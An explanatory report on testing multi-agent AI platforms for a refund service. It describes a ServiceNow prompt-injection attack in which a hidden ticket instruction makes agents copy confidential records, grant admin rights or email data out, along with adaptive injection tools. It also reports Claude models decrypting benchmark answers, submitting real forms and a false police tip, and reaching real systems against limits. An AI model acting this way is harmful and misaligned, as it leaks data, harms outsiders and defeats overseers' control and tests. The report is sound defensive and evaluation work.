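ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how one of its researchers, Aaron Costello, had used ServiceNow's Now Assist agents to get around access rules.

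Costello tested ServiceNow's agents with the platform's protection against prompt injection turned on throughout. He created an account that could write support tickets but not read other people's, and put hidden instructions for agents in a ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise that ticket. The agent couldn't follow the instructions by itself, so it recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the ticket owned by Costello's account. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights or sent data out by email.

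Three default settings made this possible. The underlying model supported agents finding one another, the platform grouped agents deployed in the same place into one team, and it made each newly published agent visible to the rest. The agents also ran with the permissions of the person who started the conversation. The access rules worked as designed, because the administrator had permission to read the confidential ticket, but they could not detect that the request came from someone without that permission.

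ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, according to The Hacker News (2025). Its position is partly reasonable, because customers pay for agents that can find help, and they can restrict this feature. But customers can't change a setting they don't know about, and AppOmni says most administrators don't realise that the components behind agent discovery exist. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it benefits when customers are alarmed, though its account is detailed enough for them to check.

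The reply also means that a company cannot rely on scans for missing updates to find such risks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) records that ServiceNow issued a security update in October 2025 for a different flaw in its AI platform, one that let someone without an account impersonate a user. A company that installed the update would have removed that flaw but would still have had the default settings that Costello used.

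### Failures without an attacker

Agents also fail in ordinary use. The best-known classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it by studying 150 records of agents at work, then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. It has 14 types of failure in three categories:

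| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its role, repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or guesses instead of asking |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The system stops too early, or checks badly or not at all |

The human annotators agreed closely on how to classify failures, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The percentages are shares of the failures observed, so they don't measure how often a system fails. They also come from older models and research frameworks. A company can use the list to decide what to look for, but it needs its own records to learn which failures are common on its platform.

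The large share for system design suggests that a better model won't fix everything. A more capable lead agent may still keep asking the other agents for updates if nobody tells it when the refund job is finished. But the categories overlap. An agent may guess an order number because its instructions were vague, because it failed to ask, or because nothing checked the answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later classification, therefore allows several labels for one failure. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same breakdowns happen in runs that end well.

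A run can end well despite serious failures along the way. In one test by Shekkizhar and colleagues, two agents negotiated compensation for a service breakdown and agreed on $24,000. The result passed all ten outcome checks, but the supplier's agent had revealed confidential details about the breakdown's cause and scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. In other runs, lead agents stated that a file was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it.

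### Injecting faults on purpose

Records of past failures show what went wrong, but not whether the system could have recovered. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted five faults from MAST into a chain of calculations in which each step used the result of an earlier one. They measured how often the final answer was still correct, how many later steps the fault spoiled, and how long the system took to detect it. They then described the same calculations as a loan application passing through four job roles. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

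| Inserted fault | Correct final answer, arithmetic | Correct final answer, loan version |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| A wrong value enters the context | 0% | 0% |
| Two subagents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The system acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, the failure was obvious, so the model did the calculation itself. But a wrong value in the context looks like any other value. Retrying didn't help because the wrong value was still there, and it delayed detection. In the shop, if the order agent reports the wrong purchase date, the lead agent can check the returns policy five times and get the same wrong answer each time.

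A hidden fault spoiled more later steps in longer chains, averaging 0.9 in three-step chains and 4.7 out of a possible five in seven-step chains. The test's design partly explains this, since every later step depends on an earlier result.

The researchers also tried having a model detect and repair the hidden faults. It recovered the correct answer 67% of the time when it was given the correct earlier value, but only 8% of the time without it, about the same as with no repair step. Telling an agent to look for mistakes is therefore much less useful than giving it reliable information to check against.

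OrchestraBench has a major limitation as a test of delegation because these experiments used only one agent, which carried out each step in turn. The researchers inserted the faults through its prompts. Real subagents might question a strange value or each add mistakes of their own. The researchers repeated the arithmetic version with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and found much the same pattern, but did not test models from other companies.

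### Ten steps and five runs

Reliable steps can add up to an unreliable task. If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time:

*0.98¹⁰ = 0.817*

To succeed 95% of the time, the task would need steps that each succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Failures are often not independent. The task could succeed up to 98% of the time if all ten steps tend to fail together, for example because the same database is down, but only 80% of the time if no two steps ever fail in the same run. The calculation also assumes that every step has to succeed. A system that detects and repairs a failed step will do better, but in OrchestraBench recovery depended heavily on the type of fault.

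Repeating a task raises a similar problem. If a task succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it succeeds in all of five runs only 59% of the time:

*0.9⁵ = 0.590*

A company can't work out from a 90% average success rate how many of its tasks will pass five times in a row. If it tests 100 tasks and each has a 90% chance of success on every run, about 59 will pass all five runs. If 90 of the tasks always succeed and 10 always fail, the average is still 90%, but 90 tasks will pass all five. The second system would be easier to manage, because the company could stop giving it the ten tasks that fail. The company can only tell which system it has if it records the results for each task separately.

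The 90% figure is the relevant one for a customer who asks for a single refund. For a job that runs every night, such as paying approved refunds in bulk, the 59% is more informative because it is the chance of five nights without a failure.

### Narrower permissions

In the shop, the subagent that reads customers' attachments doesn't need the right to issue refunds. But withholding that right helps only if the subagent can't get the refund agent to issue them instead. AppOmni therefore recommends putting agents on separate teams, so that one handling untrusted text can't delegate to a more powerful one. An attack in that text could still misuse whatever the agents on the reading agent's team can do.

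The platform could also limit each action according to where the request came from. If an administrator's agent acts on something in a customer's ticket, it would get only the rights that the administrator and the customer share. This would have stopped the copying in Costello's test, because the ticket's author could not read the confidential ticket. It would also block some legitimate work, such as comparing a customer's complaint with internal notes, unless the administrator approved it.

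To apply such a rule, the platform has to track which text is untrusted as agents pass it around. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested a defence that does this. A single-agent version, CaMeL, stops untrusted tool results from directly changing an agent's plan. When each agent had its own CaMeL, an average of 0.2% of attacks still succeeded, all because the next agent had no record that the data it received was untrusted. The version that tracked untrusted data across agents stopped them all. Like the result for GPT-5.5, this result comes from a fixed set of attacks.

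### Typed actions

Agents usually delegate in ordinary language, so the recipient has to work out exactly what to do. A stricter alternative is a typed action, which has a fixed name and a fixed list of fields that the company's own software checks before changing anything. For example, a refund action might require an order number, an amount and a reason. The software could then reject a refund larger than the order, regardless of what the agents had told one another.

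In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested this approach in an application for managing customer records. Their system shows the model only the actions the current user may take, rejects incomplete requests with a list of missing fields, asks the user to choose when several records match, and waits for approval before sensitive tasks. They ran 25 tasks with these protections on and again with most of them off.

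| | Protections on | Protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 | 17 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks needing further human input | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe actions affected the wrong customer. In one type of task, the user asked for a change to "John" when there were three customers with that name. The application's own access checks didn't help, because the user was allowed to edit all three. However, those checks stopped three unauthorised actions when the added protections were off, so a company's existing software may already provide some of this defence.

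The protections also helped the model finish its work. When it left out a required field, it received the name of the field and could ask the user. Without the protections, it got a general error and had to guess.

The test is too small to show how safe the system is. Even if the system acted unsafely on 11% of tasks, a random sample of 25 tasks would show no unsafe actions about 5% of the time. If the protections made no difference, two unsafe actions would both occur in the same version about half the time. The researchers were testing their own design, and they ran each task once on each version with one older model, GPT-4o mini.

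Sohail and Haider argue that some of the protections don't need repeated trials because ordinary code enforces them. If the code removes the delete action from the list, the model can't call it, however often the test runs. The argument is good when the code works correctly, but the rules can still be wrong. During the evaluation, a mistake in one action's definition made five valid attempts fail in a row. The opposite mistake could let bad requests through every time.

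The test also included no attacker and no delegation between agents. A typed refund action would stop a hijacked agent from running arbitrary code through the refund system, but the agent could still submit a correctly completed refund request for the wrong person.

### Independent checks

A check can catch a correctly formatted mistake if it uses a source the agents can't change. Before paying, the shop's software can read the order total and delivery status from the order database rather than from a subagent's report. Since agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues never rechecked facts on their own, the platform should require this check.

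Suppose such checks catch 80% of failures at each of the ten steps, and the system always repairs the failures it catches. The failure rate per step then falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole task succeeds 96% of the time instead of 82%. The improvement would be smaller if the checks tended to miss the same mistakes the agents make.

A second model may not be a reliable checker. In TrustFork, the lead agent still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a subagent in the same model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from a different family. A second model also helps little if it reads the same forged file as the lead agent, or if its verdict passes through an intermediary that can alter it.

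Consulting more subagents doesn't guarantee a better decision. When the lead agent had to consult all four, the share of tasks in which it adopted unsafe advice fell from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread dropped by only five points. A safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks with a dangerous recommendation but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The platform therefore needs a rule for when subagents disagree, such as stopping the refund until someone resolves the disagreement.

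Timing also matters. When the lead agent consulted all four subagents and received contrary evidence, risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came after. In OpenCode, requiring a check first improved six of eight measures but raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. In another program, OpenClaw, the same requirement made six of the eight worse. OpenClaw's lead agents saw a safer answer in only 20% of tasks, so the checks often gave them little basis for a correction.

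### Human approval

A person can stop an action that every automatic check has missed. In Costello's test, an administrator who had to approve each change might have noticed that a request to categorise one ticket had become a request to copy another. AppOmni recommends requiring this approval, known as supervised mode, for any tool that changes records or sends email. It also warns about a setting, off by default, that lets an agent with one unsupervised tool use all of its tools without supervision.

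Human approval takes a lot of staff time at scale. In the Bounded Autonomy test, 8 of 25 tasks needed further input from a person. If the shop handled 10,000 refunds a day and the same share needed a person's input, staff would have to make 3,200 decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, that is almost 27 hours of work. The test included an unusual number of difficult cases, so the real share should be lower, but the shop would still need to choose which refunds a person reviews. It could require approval for refunds above a certain amount, for refunds to a changed bank account, or whenever the agents disagree.

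People who approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them carefully. They can also be misled by the same report that misled the lead agent. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, such as "refund for damaged parcel", the approver can't tell whether the agent has picked the wrong customer. The shop's own software should fill in the customer's name, the order and the amount from its records, and show the original message that led to the request.

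## Designing a test of the whole platform

A test of the whole platform should show whether the shop paid the right person the right amount, whichever models and agents handled the request. The company first lists the outcomes it cannot accept. It tests single parts, then complete tasks, and then adds attackers. It repeats the runs and checks its own records after each run.

### Forbidden outcomes and untrusted inputs

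For the refund assistant, the list might read:

- The shop pays the wrong person, pays twice or refunds more than the customer spent.
- One customer sees another customer's details.
- A request goes to a model that the shop has not approved for customer data.
- A refund leaves no log entry linking it to the request that caused it.

A program can check each of these against a record, unlike a goal such as "the assistant behaves responsibly". *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends mandatory gates for failures of this kind. A platform that fails a gate fails the whole test, however high its average score, so a clear and polite reply can't make up for a payment to the wrong account.

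The company then traces who can write each piece of text the platform reads. Customers write messages and attachments, and staff edit the returns policy. The shop owns the order database, but outsiders may have written some of the text in it, such as a courier's delivery note or a customer's account name. Later in the test, the company can put hostile text in any field that an outsider or a low-privileged employee can fill in.

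### Freezing and recording the configuration

A tester can't reproduce a failure without knowing what was running. The test record should include the gateway's software version, the router's version, mode and permitted models, each agent's instructions and tools, the guardrail settings, the users' permissions and the documents that agents can search. The company can keep most of these fixed during a test, but it may not be able to fix the model pool, so it should also log which model produced each answer.

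Before each run, the tester restores the databases and empties the caches. Otherwise, the shop may already have refunded the broken parcel when the second run starts. Badagi and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time, for example by trying a new model with the old instructions before rewriting them.

The test traffic can also distort the results. In May 2026, Microsoft listed a default limit of 250 requests a minute for its router. If the shop starts 50 refund tasks at once and each makes eight model calls in the first minute, the 400 calls will exceed that limit, and some tasks may fail for reasons unrelated to the attack under test.

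### From single parts to whole tasks

Badagi and colleagues arrange tests in five layers, numbered from 0 to 4:

| Layer | What it tests | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary software, with no live model | The refund tool rejects an amount larger than the order |
| 1 | One component that uses a model | Document search finds the current returns policy |
| 2 | One agent over several steps | The order agent looks up the right order with the right details |
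| 3 | Several agents together | The lead agent passes on the refund limit |
| 4 | The business result, including under attack | The right customer receives the right amount |

Tests in the lower layers take less time and make it easier to locate a fault. If the refund tool accepts a negative amount, a layer 0 test detects that in a fraction of a second. In a test of a complete task, the same fault might look like an error by the agent and take a day to trace.

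At layer 2, the tester checks the steps the agent took as well as its answer. An agent that approves a valid refund without looking up the order is right by luck, and will approve an invalid one in the same way. For most tasks, it is better to list the steps the agent must take, such as reading the order record, and those it must not take, than to require an exact sequence. An exact sequence would fail an agent that found another sensible way to do the task.

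Testing handoffs between agents requires scenarios in which losing information changes the result. Suppose the lead agent has to tell the refund agent about a $50 limit. The tester runs an $80 claim twice, once with the limit in the instructions and once without it. If both runs end the same way, the scenario can't detect a lost limit, and the tester needs a different scenario.

The platform's ways of recovering from a failure also need their own scenarios, because running them by accident during other tests doesn't count as testing them. The tester makes a tool return an error, an empty result or a garbled one, and specifies in advance whether the platform should retry, use another source, ask the customer or stop.

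### Checking what changed

The assistant's reply is weak evidence of what the platform did. An agent may pay a claim and then tell the customer that a colleague will look into it, or announce a refund that never left the payment queue. The tester therefore copies the relevant records before the task and compares them with the same records afterwards.

For a valid $20 claim, the expected difference might be one refund of $20 against one order, one email to that customer and one set of log entries. Any other result is a failure, even if the reply is perfect. The tester should include outgoing messages and scheduled jobs in the comparison and repeat it after any delayed jobs have run, because an agent can queue a payment that appears an hour later.

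### Three published approaches

*AI Assurance* offers a plan but no measured results. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) provides open-source software for security tests and demonstrates it with a jailbreak test of 25 conversations, run on nine downloadable models. In each conversation, a user invents a reason for asking about a crime and works up to the harmful question over several turns. Microsoft's open-source evaluation pipeline helps customers decide whether the company's router is worth using.

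| | *AI Assurance* | AVISE | Microsoft's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Components, agents, handoffs, recovery and business results | Whether a model gives harmful answers over several turns | Quality, cost, speed and which model answered |
| Compares with | Earlier scores and set thresholds | The same attack with and without adaptation | One baseline model chosen by the customer |
| Attacks | Recommended, without a measured example | Central to the test | None described |
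| Main omissions for a platform | The router's choice of model and the gateway's permissions | Tools, delegation, permissions and outages | Permissions, outages and changes to business records |

The three are largely complementary. A company could use the layers to plan its coverage, Microsoft's tool to measure what routing saves on its own prompts, and AVISE to look for harmful answers. AVISE requires only that its target take in text and return text, so a company could use it to test a whole platform instead of a single model. But the published test checks only the final reply, so it would not detect a refund made along the way.

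Microsoft's tool also shows how much restricting the pool of models lowers quality and raises the price, which helps a company that wants to exclude models for safety reasons. Microsoft advises keeping prompts within the smallest context window in the pool, which avoids errors in a cost comparison. But a safety test also needs to include some prompts that exceed that limit.

None of the three centers on checking the final state of business systems. *AI Assurance* comes closest by measuring whether the user achieved their goal, but it relies on a person or a model to judge this. For a refund, checking the payment record is more reliable.

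### Five tests for the refund assistant

The shop runs these tests on a copy of the platform with invented customers, a copy of the order database and a fake payment service. The sample sizes and limits are examples that a company would adjust to suit its own losses.

| Test | What the tester does | Measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | Sends 300 honest messages, then the same ones with text added to sway the router | The model behind each answer, and each user's share of requests to the strong model | No unapproved model answers, and no user exceeds the shop's 50% cap |
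| Provider outage | Blocks the usual provider at various points in 100 tasks | Payments made, and tasks completed or passed to staff | No duplicate payment or unapproved model, and at least 95 tasks completed or passed on |
| Injected document | Places hostile instructions or false policies in 300 tasks | Share of all 300 that end in a forbidden outcome | None |
| Low-privileged user | Tries every refund function from an account with no refund rights | Attempts that change a record or reveal another customer's data | None, for any function |
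| Misleading subagent report | Replaces the order agent's true report with a false one in 300 tasks | Refund decisions that contradict the order database | None |

The routing test should also cover mistakes that happen without an attacker. The router makes a mistake when it sends an honest message to a model that can't handle it, so the tester scores the weak model's refund decisions separately. The shop might require 95% of them to be correct.

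In the outage test, the riskiest moment to cut the connection is after the refund agent has paid but before it reports back. The replacement model then receives a claim with no confirmed payment and may pay it again. A count of completed tasks would not reveal the second payment, because the customer did receive a refund.

In about half the tasks, the injected document should contain false facts but no instructions, like the forged records that Wang and Mannby planted. The tester should also vary how much the customer's request specifies, from "Refund $20 for order 1842," which leaves little for the document to influence, to "please sort out the attached," which lets the document determine the whole action.

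The low-privileged user can try each function directly, and can also leave text in a ticket for a manager's agent to read later, as Costello did on ServiceNow. Nobody can list every wording for that second attack, so the tester treats it as another kind of injected document and counts the results the same way.

The test needs misleading reports with errors in both directions. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days. In some tasks, the parcel arrived 40 days ago, but the false report puts the delivery 10 days ago. In others, it arrived 10 days ago, but the report puts it 40 days ago. A platform that refuses doubtful claims would pass the first kind of task and fail the second. The tester also runs each task with the true report to confirm that the false one caused any error.

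The tester repeats each task to see whether the result is stable. Badagi and colleagues call a case "flaky" if it mostly passes but sometimes fails. When a case tests for a forbidden outcome, a flaky result counts as a failure because an attacker can try again.

### Forty attacks and no failures

Engineers at Rakuten, an online retailer, tested a platform of five agents that answers questions about business data. In *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*, Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues (2026) report that the platform blocked all 40 hostile inputs they tried. They conclude that this confirms it is ready for several customers to share.

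The number 40 limits what the result can show, even on generous assumptions. If each independent attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072*

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 7.2%. The quick approximation 3 ÷ n gives 7.5%. To bring the bound below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent attempts without a failure, which is why three of the shop's tests use 300. A bound of 0.1% needs 2,995 such attempts.

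Even 1% may be too high. If the shop receives 10 attacks a day and 1% succeed, it makes one forbidden refund every ten days on average.

When some attacks succeed, the tester needs an interval rather than a single bound. AVISE uses the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples and rates near zero. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

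*[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

According to the automatic judge, one of the nine models, Qwen 3.5, gave a harmful answer in 2 of 25 adapted conversations. That is 8%, with an interval of 2% to 25%. Another model failed in 3 of 25, but a difference of one conversation is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

### Why hand-picked attacks don't justify the bound

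The calculation assumes that the 40 attacks are a random sample of those the platform will face, but Manoj and colleagues chose them. Four of the six examples they list try to insert database commands such as DROP or DELETE, and a fifth is only an off-topic question. The result therefore gives no statistical limit for other kinds of attack.

Similar attacks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 40 attacks fall into eight groups, and all the attacks in a group succeed or fail together because they depend on the same filter rule, the test contains only eight independent trials. The upper bound then rises from 7.2% to 31%.

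Even a random sample of attacks would not show how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. Suppose 1% of all possible attacks work every time. A random sample of 40 would miss all of them 67% of the time, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

The Rakuten test does show that some protection was working, since a single agent with the same model blocked only 21 of the 40 attacks. But the researchers had also removed one of the input filters from the single-agent version, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of using several agents from the benefit of the filter.

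### Attackers who adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates adaptive prompt injection. The program starts with known attacks and records how often each succeeds. A language model then uses the scores to suggest why some attempts failed and writes a new attack. After six rounds, the program keeps the best of the new attacks. It receives only the outcome of each attempt and has no access to the inside of the agent or its defence.

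The researchers tested ten defences. The table gives results for four of them on agents using GPT-4o mini, an older model. Each figure is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier removes suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
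| DataFilter | A language model cleans the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | The agent may take only actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A fixed list of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because the defence may have learned to recognise those particular attacks. An attacker can reword the text so that it looks different but serves the same purpose. The gap in success rates between fixed and adapted attacks can be far larger than in this table. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that a defence with a 2% attack success rate on a standard benchmark let through 96% of adapted attacks in the same setting.

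Defences that restrict what an agent can do generally resisted attacks better than those that try to recognise hostile text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. The one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it. The shop can check refunds against the order database in the same way, but it can't use a lookup to check whether a returns policy is being applied fairly.

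The precision of the user's request also made a large difference. With PIGuard on the GPT-4o mini agent, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of tasks where the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of tasks where the user left a document to specify the action. A test that uses only precise requests would therefore miss the cases where customers most need help and attackers are most likely to succeed.

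Some practical rules follow for the shop's own test:

- Run the attacks with the defence switched off as well. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so even a useless filter would have looked excellent.
- Keep the fixed attacks alongside the adapted ones. Against some weak defences, AutoDojo's new attacks did worse than the old ones.
- Record how many attempts the attacker made and what feedback they received, because more of either makes success more likely.
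- Test the complete platform, so that an attack has to get through the guardrail, router and agents in turn.

An unsuccessful search for attacks also proves little unless the search was working. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, reports a test with an automatic attacker that never received a useful signal about which attempts were better. The paper does not treat the attacker's failure as evidence that the defence is robust. A tester can first run the attack program on an unprotected copy of the platform. If it fails there, the program may be at fault.

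### The cost of blocking honest customers

A platform that refuses every refund would pass most of the attack tests. Each attack therefore needs a legitimate counterpart: a genuine policy document for the forged one, a manager with refund rights for the employee without them, and an unusual but valid claim for the fraudulent one.

AutoDojo measured how defences affect ordinary work by counting the tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced completion by between a quarter and a half on every model, because they removed text that the agent needed. DRIFT cut completion from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent, a strong defence that limits the tools an agent may use, lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points, although adapted attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini.

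If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a day and a defence lowers completion by 18 percentage points, staff must handle 1,800 more claims a day, which takes 150 hours at five minutes each. The shop might require the platform to complete at least 95% of 300 honest tasks. If it completes exactly 285, the Wilson interval runs from 92% to 97%, so the test can't rule out a true rate slightly below the target.

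### When a model marks the answers

People can't read every reply in a large test, so testers often have a language model judge them, but the judge makes mistakes. Lempinen and colleagues checked their judge by reading all 450 conversations in the AVISE demonstration. Half used fixed messages, and in the other half a second model adapted the messages to the target's replies.

| | Harmful answers according to the judge | Harmful answers according to the researchers | Judge's accuracy |
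|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages (225 conversations) | 60 | 19 | 79% |
| Adapted messages (225 conversations) | 113 | 108 | 92% |

With fixed messages, only 16 of the 60 answers the judge marked as harmful were actually harmful, a precision of 27%. The conversations had often drifted from the script, and the judge was set up for answers to the adapted version. A judge that works well on one test may therefore fail on a slightly different one.

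The judge's errors can reverse a conclusion. For one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge counted 13 harmful answers with fixed messages and 10 with adapted ones, which suggests that adaptation weakened the attack. The researchers counted 2 with fixed messages and 6 with adapted ones, which suggests that adaptation strengthened it.

As with guardrails, most of the judge's alarms are false when real failures are rare. On adapted messages, the judge wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless answers and caught 94% of harmful ones. In a test of 300 tasks with three real failures, a judge with those error rates would flag about 33 tasks, of which about three would be real failures. Someone has to read every flagged case, and a random sample of the others to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

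Agreement with experts on general quality does not show that a judge can detect rare failures. Manoj and colleagues had three experts score 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.89 with their model judge, which gave slightly higher scores than the experts did. This supports their quality scores, but a judge with the same correlation could still miss the one answer in 300 that reveals a customer's address.

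The simplest way to reduce these errors is to use the judge less. Ordinary code can compare payments, model names and permissions exactly, so the judge is needed only for matters such as whether an explanation was clear. Badagi and colleagues recommend having the judge score one quality at a time, because a combined score doesn't show the reason for a failure. When the judge compares two answers, Microsoft's tool runs the comparison twice with the order reversed, since models can favour whichever answer comes first.

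### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. In February 2026, Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reasoned about whether it was under evaluation. Anthropic found a moderate effect on the behaviour of the model, which generally complied more with safety expectations. Anthropic did not think this had stopped it from finding important problems, partly because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use. A company that rents the model can't examine its internal workings, so it relies more on realistic tests.

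Recognising a test can also help a model cheat. PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* summarises an Anthropic account of two cases in which the model guessed that a hard search question came from a benchmark, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Unintended solutions of all kinds occurred on 0.87% of problems when several agents worked together and 0.24% when one worked alone. Testers should therefore keep the expected answers out of any system the agents can search.

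The shop can build its tasks from past customer messages, replacing the personal details, and give its invented customers ordinary names and order histories. It should mix attacks with honest requests, because 300 suspicious claims in a row would look nothing like a normal day's requests. After launch, it can compare how the platform handles similar real and test requests. If the assistant asks for proof of purchase in 90% of test cases but only 60% of comparable real ones, it is probably less careful in real use than the test results suggest.

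### Keeping tests away from real systems

Realistic tests can cause damage outside the test. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes Anthropic's October 2026 report of unintended actions on live websites. In one test, a research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would appear first.

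Haiku also sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police found that the tip had gone to spam, but objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic switched off internet access for all internal tests of Claude until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

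*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The shop's outage test creates obstacles, so it needs particularly good isolation. An agent that can't reach the fake payment service may look for another way to pay.

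Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes precautions for cybersecurity tests, many of which would suit the shop. The test environment has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the environment, and testers check the isolation before every evaluation. They also confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for unintended routes when a task is impossible. A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

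When a platform uses models from several providers, only the gateway needs to connect to them. The shop can give the gateway separate test keys with low spending limits and block every other outgoing connection. The test copy should contain no real payment credentials, customer addresses or working email accounts, so that if the fake payment service fails, the agents can't fall back on a real one.

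The agents' instructions should also describe the limits accurately. Anthropic recommends telling a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models in cybersecurity tests reached real organisations' systems after someone had mistakenly left internet access open. The models had been told that they had no access, and Anthropic later found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A tester who invents a convincing shop therefore still needs to tell the agents their true limits, and to check those limits by trying to reach an outside server that the company owns.

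## From test results to a decision to deploy

After testing a platform, a company has to use results as different as attack success rates, prices, response times and staff opinions to decide whether to buy, release, restrict or withdraw it. The hard part is deciding whether a good result on one measure can make up for a bad one on another.

### A bank's comparison of ten platforms

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank's innovation laboratory compared ten platforms for building agents, including products from Google, Microsoft and UiPath. The laboratory first researched each vendor's age, funding, customers and hosting options. Vendors then demonstrated their platforms on three kinds of work: assessing credit risk, answering questions from documents and automating processes. A panel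 of technical and business staff rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine capabilities, such as planning, memory, use of tools and explaining its behaviour. A platform's total score is the sum of its nine average ratings, so it can range from 9 to 90.

Five platforms scored between 61.7 and 69.2, three between 41.4 and 43.0, and the last two 37.0 and 32.0. But the ratings meant to measure nine different capabilities rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.98. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. Some platforms may really be better at everything, but a better presentation could produce the same ratings. Portia AI received only 2.33 for evaluation and explainability, although its documentation describes features built for that purpose. The researchers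 think its demonstration probably didn't cover them.

The three groups stayed the same when the researchers changed the weights, for example by doubling the weight on ease of use. This supports the grouping less than it seems to, because every platform in the top group scored higher than every platform in the middle group on eight of the nine capabilities, so no change to those eight weights could have moved a platform between the two groups. Ease of use was the exception, but it would have needed about two-thirds of the total weight to put UiPath ahead of Microsoft, and the researchers' check gave it a fifth.

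The laboratory also helped vendors prepare and did not keep individual raters' scores. For credit risk, the panel judged how well a platform might adapt to the subject, not whether its answers were right. Most of the framework's safety measures are still proposals:

| Stage | What the bank did | What the framework proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence collection | Background research and vendor demonstrations | Logs and test reports for each capability |
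| Panel ratings | Roughly 3 to 10 raters for each platform | A fixed panel, described rating levels and separate sessions |
| Controlled repeated runs | None | Several runs of each task on the buyer's own systems |
| Adversarial variants | None | The same tasks with injected text and attempts to exceed permissions |
| Mandatory gates | None | Pass or fail, before any ranking |
| Weighted scores | Equal weights, then two alternatives | Weights that depend on the risk of the work |
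| Pilot | None | Measurement of costs and benefits in real use |
| Retesting | None | The controlled runs again after every version change |

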